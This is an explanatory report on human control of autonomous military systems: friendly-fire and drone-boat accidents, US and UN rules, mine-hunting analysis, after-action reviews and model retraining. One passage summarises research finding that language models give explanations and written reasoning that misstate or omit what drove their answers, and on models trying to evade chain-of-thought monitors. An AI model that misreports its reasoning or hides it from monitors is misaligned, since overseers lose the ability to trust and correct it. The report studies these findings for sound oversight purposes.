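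But a recorded "yes" can also mislead. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at a congressional hearing in September that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and act before it did harm. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar warning from Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid blame for the results. If a targeting system leaves an officer eight seconds per target, the record will contain only the officer's name, even though the people who set that limit made much of the decision.

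US doctrine may be moving towards letting machines act unless a human vetoes the action. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting principles approved in April 2026 describe future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. Monitoring could give humans even less control than a veto if the person watching has no time or means to object. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the principles.

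### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire its missiles automatically or on a crew member's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot died.

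According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they had to cover many types of missile, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

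This failure therefore happened under consent. The crew made the decision, but they had almost nothing to base it on except the software's classification. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they had a poor picture of other traffic in the area.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes how the second shootdown happened. A command post saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The order was meant only as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Before an operator enters any command that removes the last barrier to firing, the interface should show that the weapon will then fire by itself.

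A Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that its largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would produce roughly four false warnings for every true one. The task force recommended more operator involvement, which would require changing the software, displays and training together.

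### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats off California. In one, a boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

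An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. Modular designs are vulnerable to this kind of breakdown. If one program steers and another company's program sends it commands, both must interpret a stop command the same way, and each must detect when it has lost contact with the other.

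| Cause | Patriot, 2003 | Drone boats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Displays suited to mass missile attack gave crews little help in questioning a classification | Not established; Reuters does not describe the operators' screens |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system and had little practice with false alarms | "Human error", with no details |
| Software | Missile criteria broad enough to fit a Tornado | Failed communication between onboard and external programs |
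| Other | Poor links to other units; failure of the friendly-aircraft signal | A vehicle able to accelerate while under tow |

The evidence on the boats is much weaker because it comes from videos and unnamed sources rather than a published investigation. Still, towing a boat whose engine can start by itself is dangerous, and a physical switch that isolates the engine would protect the crew even if all the software on board failed.

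Stopping a machine can also create a hazard. The Wall Street Journal reported on another Navy test in 2025 in which more than a dozen drone boats rejected their commands and idled as a precaution, which left them adrift and in the way of other vessels. Idling was a reasonable response for a single boat that had rejected its commands, but nobody seems to have planned for how a dozen idle boats would affect the surrounding traffic.

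### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It makes three demands on the interface, so that operators can make informed decisions about attacking targets:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions are theirs and which are the system's.
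- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

The weapon must also complete an attack within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon can only end the attack, so any weapon that might lose its link needs an onboard rule for doing so. A separate principle for weapons that use AI requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

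The directive does not specify how quickly deactivation must work, and it requires neither consent nor veto. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is broader than either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it means that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without manual control or a human in the loop. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

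Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave no time for consent, but it reduces senior scrutiny of the type of weapon behind the two shootdowns. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't cover the four reconnaissance aircraft in the example mission.

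Much therefore depends on how officials classify a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a developer can't avoid review by shipping one with the autonomous mode switched off.

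The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego sent a letter asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. His letter lists the ability to terminate among the existing version's protections (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the requirement on 16 September. No replacement has been made public as of December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best statement of the rules.

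### What the UN conference decided

International law has no equivalent of the directive's interface rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners wanted it to open one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

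The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the convention requires the consent of all 128 parties.

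The conference adopted no rule on how much control a person must have over an attack. The experts can still build on the elements of a possible instrument that they had already agreed on, though they had not settled its legal status (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Their wording has shifted from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase leaves more room for a weapon that acts alone after launch, depending on what counts as the context.

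Neither phrase means much until somebody specifies what the operator can see and change. *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report by Ioana Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats the interface as one of the ways people exercise control, and so as something that discussions of control should cover. But operators also need training on the particular system, machine learning can make its behaviour hard to explain on any screen, and an interface cannot make up for faults elsewhere in the design. In the Tornado case, a better display could have shown the crew how doubtful the classification was, but it could not have supplied the missing communications.

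### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the idea of "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and an operator who micromanages them. They say that the human role moves from control to command as machines become more autonomous.

Hepworth and colleagues take as their model mission command, the philosophy that many Western armies use for human subordinates. The commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the people carrying out the order. They draw on an account that gives mission command four functions: establishing intent, settling roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The first three come largely before the action. The commander keeps responsibility, authority and accountability throughout.

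The proposal suits jammed airspace, where consent and veto are both impossible. It also focuses attention on the quality of the order, which is how an operator can most help a vehicle that will soon be out of contact. The person decides before launch, perhaps over hours instead of seconds, so the time budget no longer limits the decision.

One objection is that mission command relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, which machines may lack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. Suppose a commander orders armed drones to destroy missile launchers in sector 6 to protect a convoy. The convoy turns back, and refugees stop beside the launchers. A lieutenant who knew this would see that the order had lost its purpose. A drone would hold fire only if somebody had written a rule about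 people nearby or had given it a way to learn about the convoy.

Giving orders beforehand also depends on predicting what the machine will do with them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, and Anews notes that the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. At the hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times. None of them was responding to Hepworth and colleagues, but the problem applies directly to their proposal. A commander who takes responsibility for an order without being able to foresee its results may be accountable for something that nobody really controlled.

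The contrast with control may also be overstated. A commander who sets an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets is already controlling the weapon, even without steering it. The American standard of human judgement works in much the same way. The new term could still be useful if it led armies to write better orders, but it would do harm if they took it as permission to remove the abort button from vehicles that still have a working link.

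Mission command between people also involves more contact than the proposal can count on. Jamming makes monitoring, the fourth function, difficult or impossible, and a human subordinate who doubts an order can often ask about it. A machine out of contact would need a substitute for both monitoring and asking questions, such as an order that expires after 30 minutes or a rule to hold fire whenever the scene no longer matches the commander's description.

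## Debriefing after the mission

When a vehicle returns from working out of contact, its operator may know little about the mission beyond the plan. Finding out the rest takes two separate jobs. Post-mission analysis means examining the data the vehicle brings back, by eye or with software, to learn what it found. An after-action review is a structured discussion of how the vehicle and its operator behaved, covering what the team planned, what happened, why, and what to change. A crew can do either job well and neglect the other. For example, an analyst may correctly mark every suspicious object in the sonar images without noticing that the vehicle skipped a fifth of its route.

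### From sonar images to a list of mines

Mine hunting at sea depends heavily on post-mission analysis because little data can pass through water during the mission. Camacho, Galindo and colleagues (2017) simulated such missions in *Investigation of requirements and capabilities of next-generation mine warfare unmanned underwater vehicles* and concluded that limited underwater bandwidth cancels the expected benefits of constant contact with the parent ship. The vehicle usually has to return to its ship, where the crew remove its data storage and connect it to a computer (Marine Technology Magazine, 2022).

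The main sensor is often side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to either side and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A mine appears as a bright patch with a shadow behind it, but so does a boulder. The work usually goes through these steps:

1. Analysts check that the sonar recorded properly and that the vehicle covered its route.
2. In detection, they mark every echo that could be a mine.
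3. In classification, they decide which of the marked objects are mine-like.
4. They send the positions of the mine-like objects to the commander, with an estimate of how thorough the search was.
5. In identification, a vehicle or diver goes back to each object for a closer look, often with a camera.
6. Divers or another vehicle destroy the mines.

In a paper on planning mine hunts, Brothers points out that the operator of a crewed minehunting ship first detects an object, then steers around it to classify it. An analyst studying a drone's images arguably detects and classifies objects at the same time, and if an image is unclear, has to wait for another trip to get a better view.

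Failing to check that a sensor is recording can waste hours of work. *Demining Hormuz*, by Spendley and Johnston, describes a US Navy briefing on the uncrewed boats that tow mine-hunting sonar. On several hunts the sonar recorded nothing, and the crews found out only during post-mission analysis. Each mission needed more than four hours of maintenance beforehand and an hour and a half of calibration after launch, so every failed recording wasted at least five and a half hours of preparation as well as the search itself. An alarm on the boat that sounds when the data file stops growing would catch this fault while the crew could still respond. The outlet that published *Demining Hormuz* has an investment affiliate but declared no positions related to the article.

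The towed sonar also carries an optical sensor for identifying mines. According to the U.S. Navy, the sensor's images of a mine on the seabed combine into a three-dimensional view during post-mission analysis. But the briefing reported that visual identification failed even in the fairly clear water off Southern California. The presenter wanted the Navy to identify mines from detailed sonar images, as other navies do.

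Habonneau, Bousquet and Malkasse (2019), who work for the mine-hunting equipment maker Thales, call the analysis time-consuming in *Performance Assessment of MCM Toolbox* but do not say how many hours of review each hour of survey requires. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. They assume an underwater vehicle that surveys for 20 hours and covers 1.7 square kilometres an hour on an easy seabed. With pixels about five centimetres across, its images would fill some 6,600 high-definition computer screens. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each screen would need about 18 hours, or nearly an hour of review for every hour of survey. A cluttered seabed would take longer because the vehicle has to take images from several angles and the analyst has more rocks to consider.

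### Misses and false alarms

Analysts can dismiss a mine that could sink a ship, or waste time by mistaking a rock for a mine. Habonneau and colleagues allow half an hour to investigate each mine-like object. Their target is for analysts to classify 95% of mines correctly and mistake only 5% of harmless objects for mines.

Even classifying 95% of objects correctly leaves a lot of risk. In one scenario, a boat towing sonar surveys an 8.6-square-kilometre approach to a port, which takes 2.7 hours on an easy seabed. Suppose the approach contains ten mines and 400 harmless objects, and the analysts detect them all. On average, they will flag 20 harmless objects as possible mines, which will take ten hours to investigate. They also have a 40% chance of dismissing at least one mine (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

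The analysts could flag doubtful objects more readily. If that raised the share of mines they flag to 99% and the share of harmless objects to 20%, the chance of dismissing a mine would fall to about 10%, but the false alarms would take 40 hours. The commander should choose between these settings because he or she knows how soon ships have to pass. Waiting also does harm, since even the possibility of mines can disrupt shipping and force a costly clearance, as Down To Earth's *How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them* explains.

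### What automatic target recognition changes

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor images. The analyst then checks a short list instead of thousands of screens. This saves time but may leave nobody looking at the images the software did not flag. If the software flags 90% of the mines and the analyst accepts 95% of those, 85.5% of the mines reach the commander's list. Having the analyst also examine a random sample of the unflagged images would at least show how often the software misses something.

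The US Navy's Knifefish, an underwater vehicle, uses machine learning for its post-mission analysis. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, assessed it over 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour in May 2019. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* concludes that it needed further development. The test conditions were similar to those in which the developers had trained the software, so the office could not say how it would perform elsewhere. The tests also produced no data on whether the software could tell mines from mine-like rocks and clutter, which is most of what an analyst needs from it. Hardware and software faults also delayed the analysis.

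The Navy is improving post-mission analysis for its main ship-based mine-hunting package, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. But the Navy ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E still can't determine whether the package is effective, mainly because it lacks data on two systems carried by the ship's helicopter.

Recognition software tends to fail on rough or overgrown seabeds, where the texture hides real objects and causes false detections. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, found a way to map where this happens during the mission. Their program inserts simulated objects at random places in the real sonar image, runs the recognition software on it and counts how many the software finds. Repeating this many times produces a map of where the software would probably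 have missed a mine. Processing one stretch of sonar image takes between half a second and a minute, which is fast enough to do on board, so the vehicle can go over those areas again before it returns.

Guerneve works for SeeByte, which sells such software, and the example of a vehicle using the map comes from a simulated mission. The idea is still valuable because, as with trucks under trees, finding nothing means much less where the software performs badly. The software might find nine in ten inserted objects on flat sand but only three in ten in weeds. The researchers also learned that how difficult a seabed is depends on the direction of view, so a full map needs two passes at right angles.

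*Advanced autonomy for UUV based SAS*, by Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues, describes the conventional sequence, in which nobody takes further action until the analysis is complete. Recognizing objects on board the vehicle can shorten this sequence. In November 2026 the survey company Bedrock announced that its underwater vehicles now detect and classify objects on the seabed during the survey, with people reviewing the results in real time (press release in Seapower Magazine, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review*, 2026). The Navy has also awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth nearly $100 million for software that trains mine-detection models and monitors how well they work, according to ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026). If people review only the few images that a vehicle can send, someone still has to check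 the full recording later for missed objects.

### An after-action review of the example mission

In the four-aircraft mission, aircraft 4 might return with clear images of trucks on a road outside its search area. Analysts would then have to explain in the after-action review how it got there.

Such a review also corrects the operator's mental model, their picture of how the machine behaves and why. Barber and colleagues propose reviewing how the machine behaved at particular points in the mission, with the operator choosing how much explanation to see. They expect this to correct wrong mental models and so help operators judge when to rely on the machine. This is another form of displaced transparency, with the explanation given after the mission instead of before it.

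The review begins with the plan. Aircraft 4 was to search sector 7 from minute 60 to 90 and sector 8 from minute 90 to 120. If it lost its link, it was to carry on alone and report at the end. If it came within range of a new radar, it was to leave that range and go on to the next sector.

Next, the team replays the mission on a single timeline that puts the aircraft's records beside the operator's.

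| Minute | What aircraft 4 sensed | What its software decided and did | What the operator saw | What the operator ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Normal readings | Started sector 7 | Live position | Nothing |
| 70 | Loss of link | Kept searching | "No contact" and the last known position | Nothing |
| 84 | A strong new signal, scored 0.62 as a radar | Treated it as a threat because the threshold is 0.6; found sector 8 within its range too; headed for the exit point | "Should be searching sector 7" | Nothing |
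| 90 | Return of link | Sent its position | Aircraft 4 outside its area; sector 7 marked "searched" | Nothing |
| 91 | Shapes on a road, scored 0.9 as trucks | Circled and sent images | The trucks | Nothing |
| 93 | An order | Stayed with the trucks | Live video | "Watch the trucks" |

The team then looks for where the columns differ. At minute 84 the aircraft left sector 7 while the operator believed it was still there. At minute 90 the screen was also wrong, because the ground software had marked sector 7 as searched based on the timetable, although the aircraft had left a fifth of it unseen. The operator knew that telling the aircraft to watch the trucks would leave sector 8 unsearched, but did not know that part of sector 7 would also go unsearched.

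The team compares the recording with those of the other aircraft to find the reasons. The comparison shows that the "radar" was the jammer. Aircraft 3 picked up the same signal but scored it 0.57, just under the threshold, and stayed in its area. The plan's ranking of rules didn't cover threats, so aircraft 4 used its manufacturer's default, which ranked avoiding threats above searching.

The most urgent result is a corrected map, because a convoy commander may be about to rely on the wrong one. The other lessons each need a person to act on them:

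- Planners add threats to the ranking of rules.
- The display team stops the screen from marking a sector as searched until the aircraft has confirmed it.
- Instructors teach operators that jamming can set off a false radar warning.
- Engineers examine the signal recognition software, and may use the recording to retrain it.

### The records a review needs

Without the right records, a review becomes a comparison of memories, and the aircraft's side of the story is missing.

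| Record | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Software version, including recognition models | An update may have changed the behaviour, and a replay needs the same version |
| Plan version as loaded, including default settings | The aircraft may have flown an old draft, or followed a default that nobody chose |
| Sensor data and vehicle status | They show what information the software had |
| Decisions, with the rule applied, the scores and the rejected options | A track on a map shows a turn but gives no reason for it |
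| Commands, with times of sending, receipt, acceptance and action | They show where an order was delayed or refused |
| Operator inputs, and what was on the screen | The station may have received a warning and displayed it on a page that nobody had open |
| Link status and gaps in the recording | They distinguish "nothing happened" from "nothing recorded" |
| Clock settings | Events from different logs have to go in the right order |

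Mismatched clocks are easy to overlook. If the ground station's clock ran two minutes ahead of the aircraft's, the log would show aircraft 4 starting to watch the trucks before the operator ordered it to, and a reviewer might conclude that the aircraft had acted by itself.

Storage also limits what can be recorded, since video from four aircraft over three hours takes up far more space than a list of decisions. A sensible compromise is to keep all decisions and commands but save full sensor data only for a few minutes before and after each departure from the plan.

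### Whether to believe a machine's account of its reasons

With a conventional planner, the team can check the machine's explanation by replaying the decision. Engineers can load the same software, plan and recorded inputs, run the decision again and check that it comes out the same. They can then change one input at a time. If aircraft 4 stays in sector 7 when they lower the radar score from 0.62 to 0.59, and goes on to sector 8 when that sector lies outside the supposed radar's range, they have established what caused the turn.

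The idea of debriefing an autonomous system is more than 30 years old. W. Lewis Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) describes an artificial fighter pilot in a simulator that could answer questions after a mission. It recalled the situation in which it had made a decision, then replayed the decision with variations to find out which factors had mattered.

Replay may produce a different decision if the software uses random numbers, or if its result depends on which of two messages arrives first, unless the log preserved those details. Replay also explains the planner better than the recognition model that feeds it. Running the recognition model again will produce the same 0.62, so engineers would have to alter the signal to learn which features made a jammer look like a radar.

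Language models are a harder case because they can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

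Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's misleading accounts were longer than its honest ones, so more detail does not mean more accuracy. The results show that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, though both models are now old and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from flying an aircraft.

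There is a case for giving a model's written reasoning some weight. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to do a task from reasoning that merely justifies an answer. When the researchers made the task hard enough that the model had to work it out in writing, the text revealed much more of what the model was doing. Debriefers should therefore prefer reasoning that the model wrote during the mission, while it was solving a difficult problem, to an explanation they request afterwards.

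If an officer asks a language model to summarize the log of the example mission, it might write, "Aircraft 4 left sector 7 to investigate trucks." This sounds plausible, but the aircraft turned at minute 84 and did not see the trucks until minute 91. A summary is safe to use if every statement links to a time-stamped log entry that the reader can check. If a language model also chose the aircraft's actions, engineers can replay its decisions with changed inputs, but they should run each version many times because the model's answers may vary between runs.

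### Hindsight and lucky outcomes

People who know how a mission ended find it hard to judge what anyone could have known at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to rate its ending as more predictable than people who were told no ending did. A reviewer who knows that aircraft 4 detected a jammer may likewise wonder how anyone could have mistaken it for a radar.

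A related error is to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions in which the doctor had the same information and the same odds. People rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient had done well. In the example mission, the trucks make it tempting to praise aircraft 4 for its initiative or to skip the review.

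The decision looks different if the team works out what it was worth at minute 84. Suppose an aircraft counts for 100 points and an ordinary sector for five, which makes the remaining search worth six, and that a real radar would mean a 20% chance of losing the aircraft. If a score of 0.62 meant a 62% chance of a real radar, staying would have lost 12.4 points on average, more than the search was worth, so leaving was right. But if only one in 20 such signals is a real radar when there is jamming, staying would have lost only one point on average, and leaving was a mistake. The trucks don't affect either calculation, and if nobody corrects the mistake, the next aircraft to make it will probably find no trucks on the road.

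To reduce both errors, the facilitator can stop the replay at minute 84, before the team learns what the signal was, and ask each person to write down what the aircraft should do. This works best with people who weren't on the mission. Crews should also review a random sample of successful missions, because debriefing only failures misses the errors in missions that went well by luck.

### Evidence that debriefing works

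There is good evidence that debriefing people improves their performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% over control groups. The average with a debrief was 0.67 standard deviations higher than the average without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team does better than about three quarters of teams without a debrief. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real settings. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

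There is little reason to expect the same gain from debriefing a machine, because a pilot who hears about an error can avoid it on the next flight, while an autonomous aircraft will repeat it until somebody changes its software, its plan or the way people use it. The operator can still learn from the discussion, so the evidence from debriefing people is most likely to apply to operators.

A few experiments have adapted the method to AI. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues asked people who knew strategy games to find the faults in an AI that played one. Participants who followed a structured review based on the military method were on average almost six times as likely to find any given fault as those who did not. Finding faults is a good part of what a military review is for, but these participants were assessing a game-playing program, not operating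 a vehicle in the field. The study also didn't test whether they would have operated the program better afterwards.

Very little evidence comes from military machines. Johnson's artificial pilot flew only in simulation, and Barber and colleagues only proposed their experiment. Aldridge and colleagues' pilot study at West Point covered only planning and execution, although the toolset they tested has "After-Action Review" in its name. None of this work compared operators who debriefed a real military vehicle with operators who did not. A fair comparison would give the operators who did not debrief the same amount of time for extra practice, since any benefit might otherwise come from spending longer with the machine.

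### Debriefing for accountability

When a mission causes harm, investigators also want to know who was responsible, which can undermine a review meant for learning. An operator who expects punishment has good reason to leave out the confusion that designers most need to hear about. The US Air Force addresses this by holding two investigations after serious accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and works only to prevent another accident, while a separate board gathers evidence for legal use and a public report. Units that operate autonomous systems could also hold two separate investigations, both using the same preserved logs.

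The contents of the logs will influence who gets blamed. In the example mission, the clearest human action on record is the operator's order at minute 93 to watch the trucks. If a convoy later drove into an ambush in the unsearched part of sector 7, a hasty inquiry might look no further than that order, even though the manufacturer had chosen the default ranking, a commander had approved a plan that left threats out, and somebody had designed a screen that marked the sector as searched. The go or no-go record shows who approved the plan. To make the other decisions as visible as the operator's, the log should also record who approved the default settings and the software version.

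Investigators also need to be able to trust the records. The unit should copy the original data before anyone processes it and store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that will no longer match if somebody alters the contents. The armed forces should also be able to read the logs without the manufacturer's help, because otherwise the company whose software is under investigation controls the main evidence.

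## Changing the system between missions

The lessons from the after-action review of the four-aircraft mission will improve the next mission only if somebody changes the plan, the software or the training. The first step is to find the cause of each problem. In a column for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, a maker of ground robots argues that engineers should record a soldier's complaint as a specific problem, rather than leave it as a voice message in a chat, and work out whether it comes from a defect, a gap in operators' training, poor integration or a new enemy countermeasure.

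### Choosing the smallest change that works

On the example mission, aircraft 4 left its sector because its software gave a jammer a radar score of 0.62, just above the 0.6 threshold. The operator's screen then marked the sector as searched. The team could respond in several ways. The times are illustrative.

| Change | In this case | Time and cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan setting | Raise the radar threshold to 0.65 | Minutes for a planner | The aircraft ignores real radars that score between 0.6 and 0.65 |
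| New rule or play | Use the higher threshold only while the link is jammed | Days, including simulated runs | It may conflict with other rules, and an enemy could use a jammer to hide a radar |
| Operator training | Teach crews that jamming can set off a false radar warning | Hours per crew, repeated for newcomers | The fault remains, and nobody can correct it while the link is down |
| Display change | Mark a sector as searched only when the aircraft confirms it | Weeks, with a software release | Operators misread the new symbols at first |
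| Retrained model | Teach the software to tell jammers from radars | Days to months, plus labelled recordings | New errors appear in situations that nobody meant to change |

The smallest change is the one that alters the machine's behaviour in the fewest other situations, and it may not be the quickest to make. Suppose the unit has recordings of 50 radars and 50 jammers. At a threshold of 0.6, the software flags 48 radars and 10 jammers. At 0.65, it flags 44 radars and 4 jammers. Raising the threshold takes a minute and prevents six needless detours, but on every future mission it also leaves aircraft exposed to radars they would have avoided at the old setting. A rule that applies only in jammed areas takes longer to write but limits that risk to those areas.

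The screen needs a separate repair, because none of the changes to the aircraft would correct it. Retraining makes sense when no rule can describe the problem, as with a new type of mine or an unfamiliar seabed.

### From returned recordings to a new model

A retrained model goes through six steps:

1. Engineers select recordings of the failure along with plenty of ordinary ones, because a model retrained only on jammers may start to mistake radars for jammers. People then label each recording with what it really was. A thousand recordings of one jammer teach the model little more than a few would.
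2. They retrain the model, keeping some whole missions aside for testing.
3. They run the old and new models on the same stored cases, both familiar and new.
4. A named person approves a particular version and accepts its known errors.
5. Crews install it on one or two aircraft first and keep the old version ready to restore.
6. Somebody tells the operators what has changed.

The third step requires comparing the two models case by case, because their averages can hide new errors. If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 stored cases right and the new one 930, the new one may have corrected 90 errors and introduced 60. The engineers should look at those 60 individually, because they matter far more if most involve the same type of radar. Success on the new cases can also mislead, since a model that correctly identifies all 20 jammers in a test could still be wrong about up to 14% of jammers, at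 the usual 95% confidence limit.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit have shortened this process for the software that recognises mines in underwater drones' sonar images. They began the project, known as AMMO, in 2022 because the Navy's models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). Five companies supplied tools for tracking, changing and reinstalling the models.

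In June 2024 the Unit announced that an update took a few days instead of six months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that a Navy exercise in autumn 2023 demonstrated a 97% reduction, which would bring six months down to five or six days.

Other accounts measure different things. In a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, the project's leader says the time to deploy a model to the drones fell from six months to less than a week. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by one of the five companies, says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, the two take 12 days together. None of these accounts defines the starting point for its measurements. For a commander, the wait starts when a drone meets an unfamiliar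 mine, and finding and labelling enough images of that mine could take longer than the retraining.

Much of the gain came from a faster way of delivering updates. Crews used to wait for hardware maintenance to update the software, and they had to take the drone out of the sea. Now they can send a new model by radio when the drone surfaces.

The published times don't show whether the new models are better. Bloomberg also reports that the project helped halve mine search time, with ten fewer sailors and missions two days shorter, but those savings come from using recognition software in the first place, not from updating it. None of the accounts gives the number of mines found or missed before and after an update. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) quotes an executive at Domino, the supplier, who forecasts that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic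 could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. Domino's monitoring under its Navy contract could eventually supply the missing figures.

### Letting soldiers correct the machine

AMMO still depends on specialists, but the US Army Research Laboratory's research programme on soldier-guided adaptation aims to let soldiers retrain machines in the field. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory* (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023) says this requires faster retraining with less data, less labelling and no experts.

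Much of the earlier work concerned driving. An expert usually adjusts a robot's navigation settings by hand, such as its top speed and the margin it keeps around obstacles. An adjustment that helps in one place can make the robot perform worse elsewhere. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* describes software that adjusts the settings based on how a person drives the whole route.

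*APPLI* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes software that adjusts a robot's driving settings using only short corrections from a person. A person followed a small wheeled robot through an obstacle course and stepped in four times, twice because it was stuck and twice because it was driving badly, for example too slowly in the open. Each time, the person drove the robot back to where the trouble began and steered it through properly. The software then searched for settings that would reproduce that driving, and learned to recognise similar places. Where its confidence was low, it used the default settings.

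| Average time to finish | Training course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 134 seconds | 109 seconds |
| After the two corrections for getting stuck | 77 seconds | 71 seconds |
| After all four corrections | 71 seconds | 59 seconds |
| After a demonstration of the full course | 78 seconds | 62 seconds |

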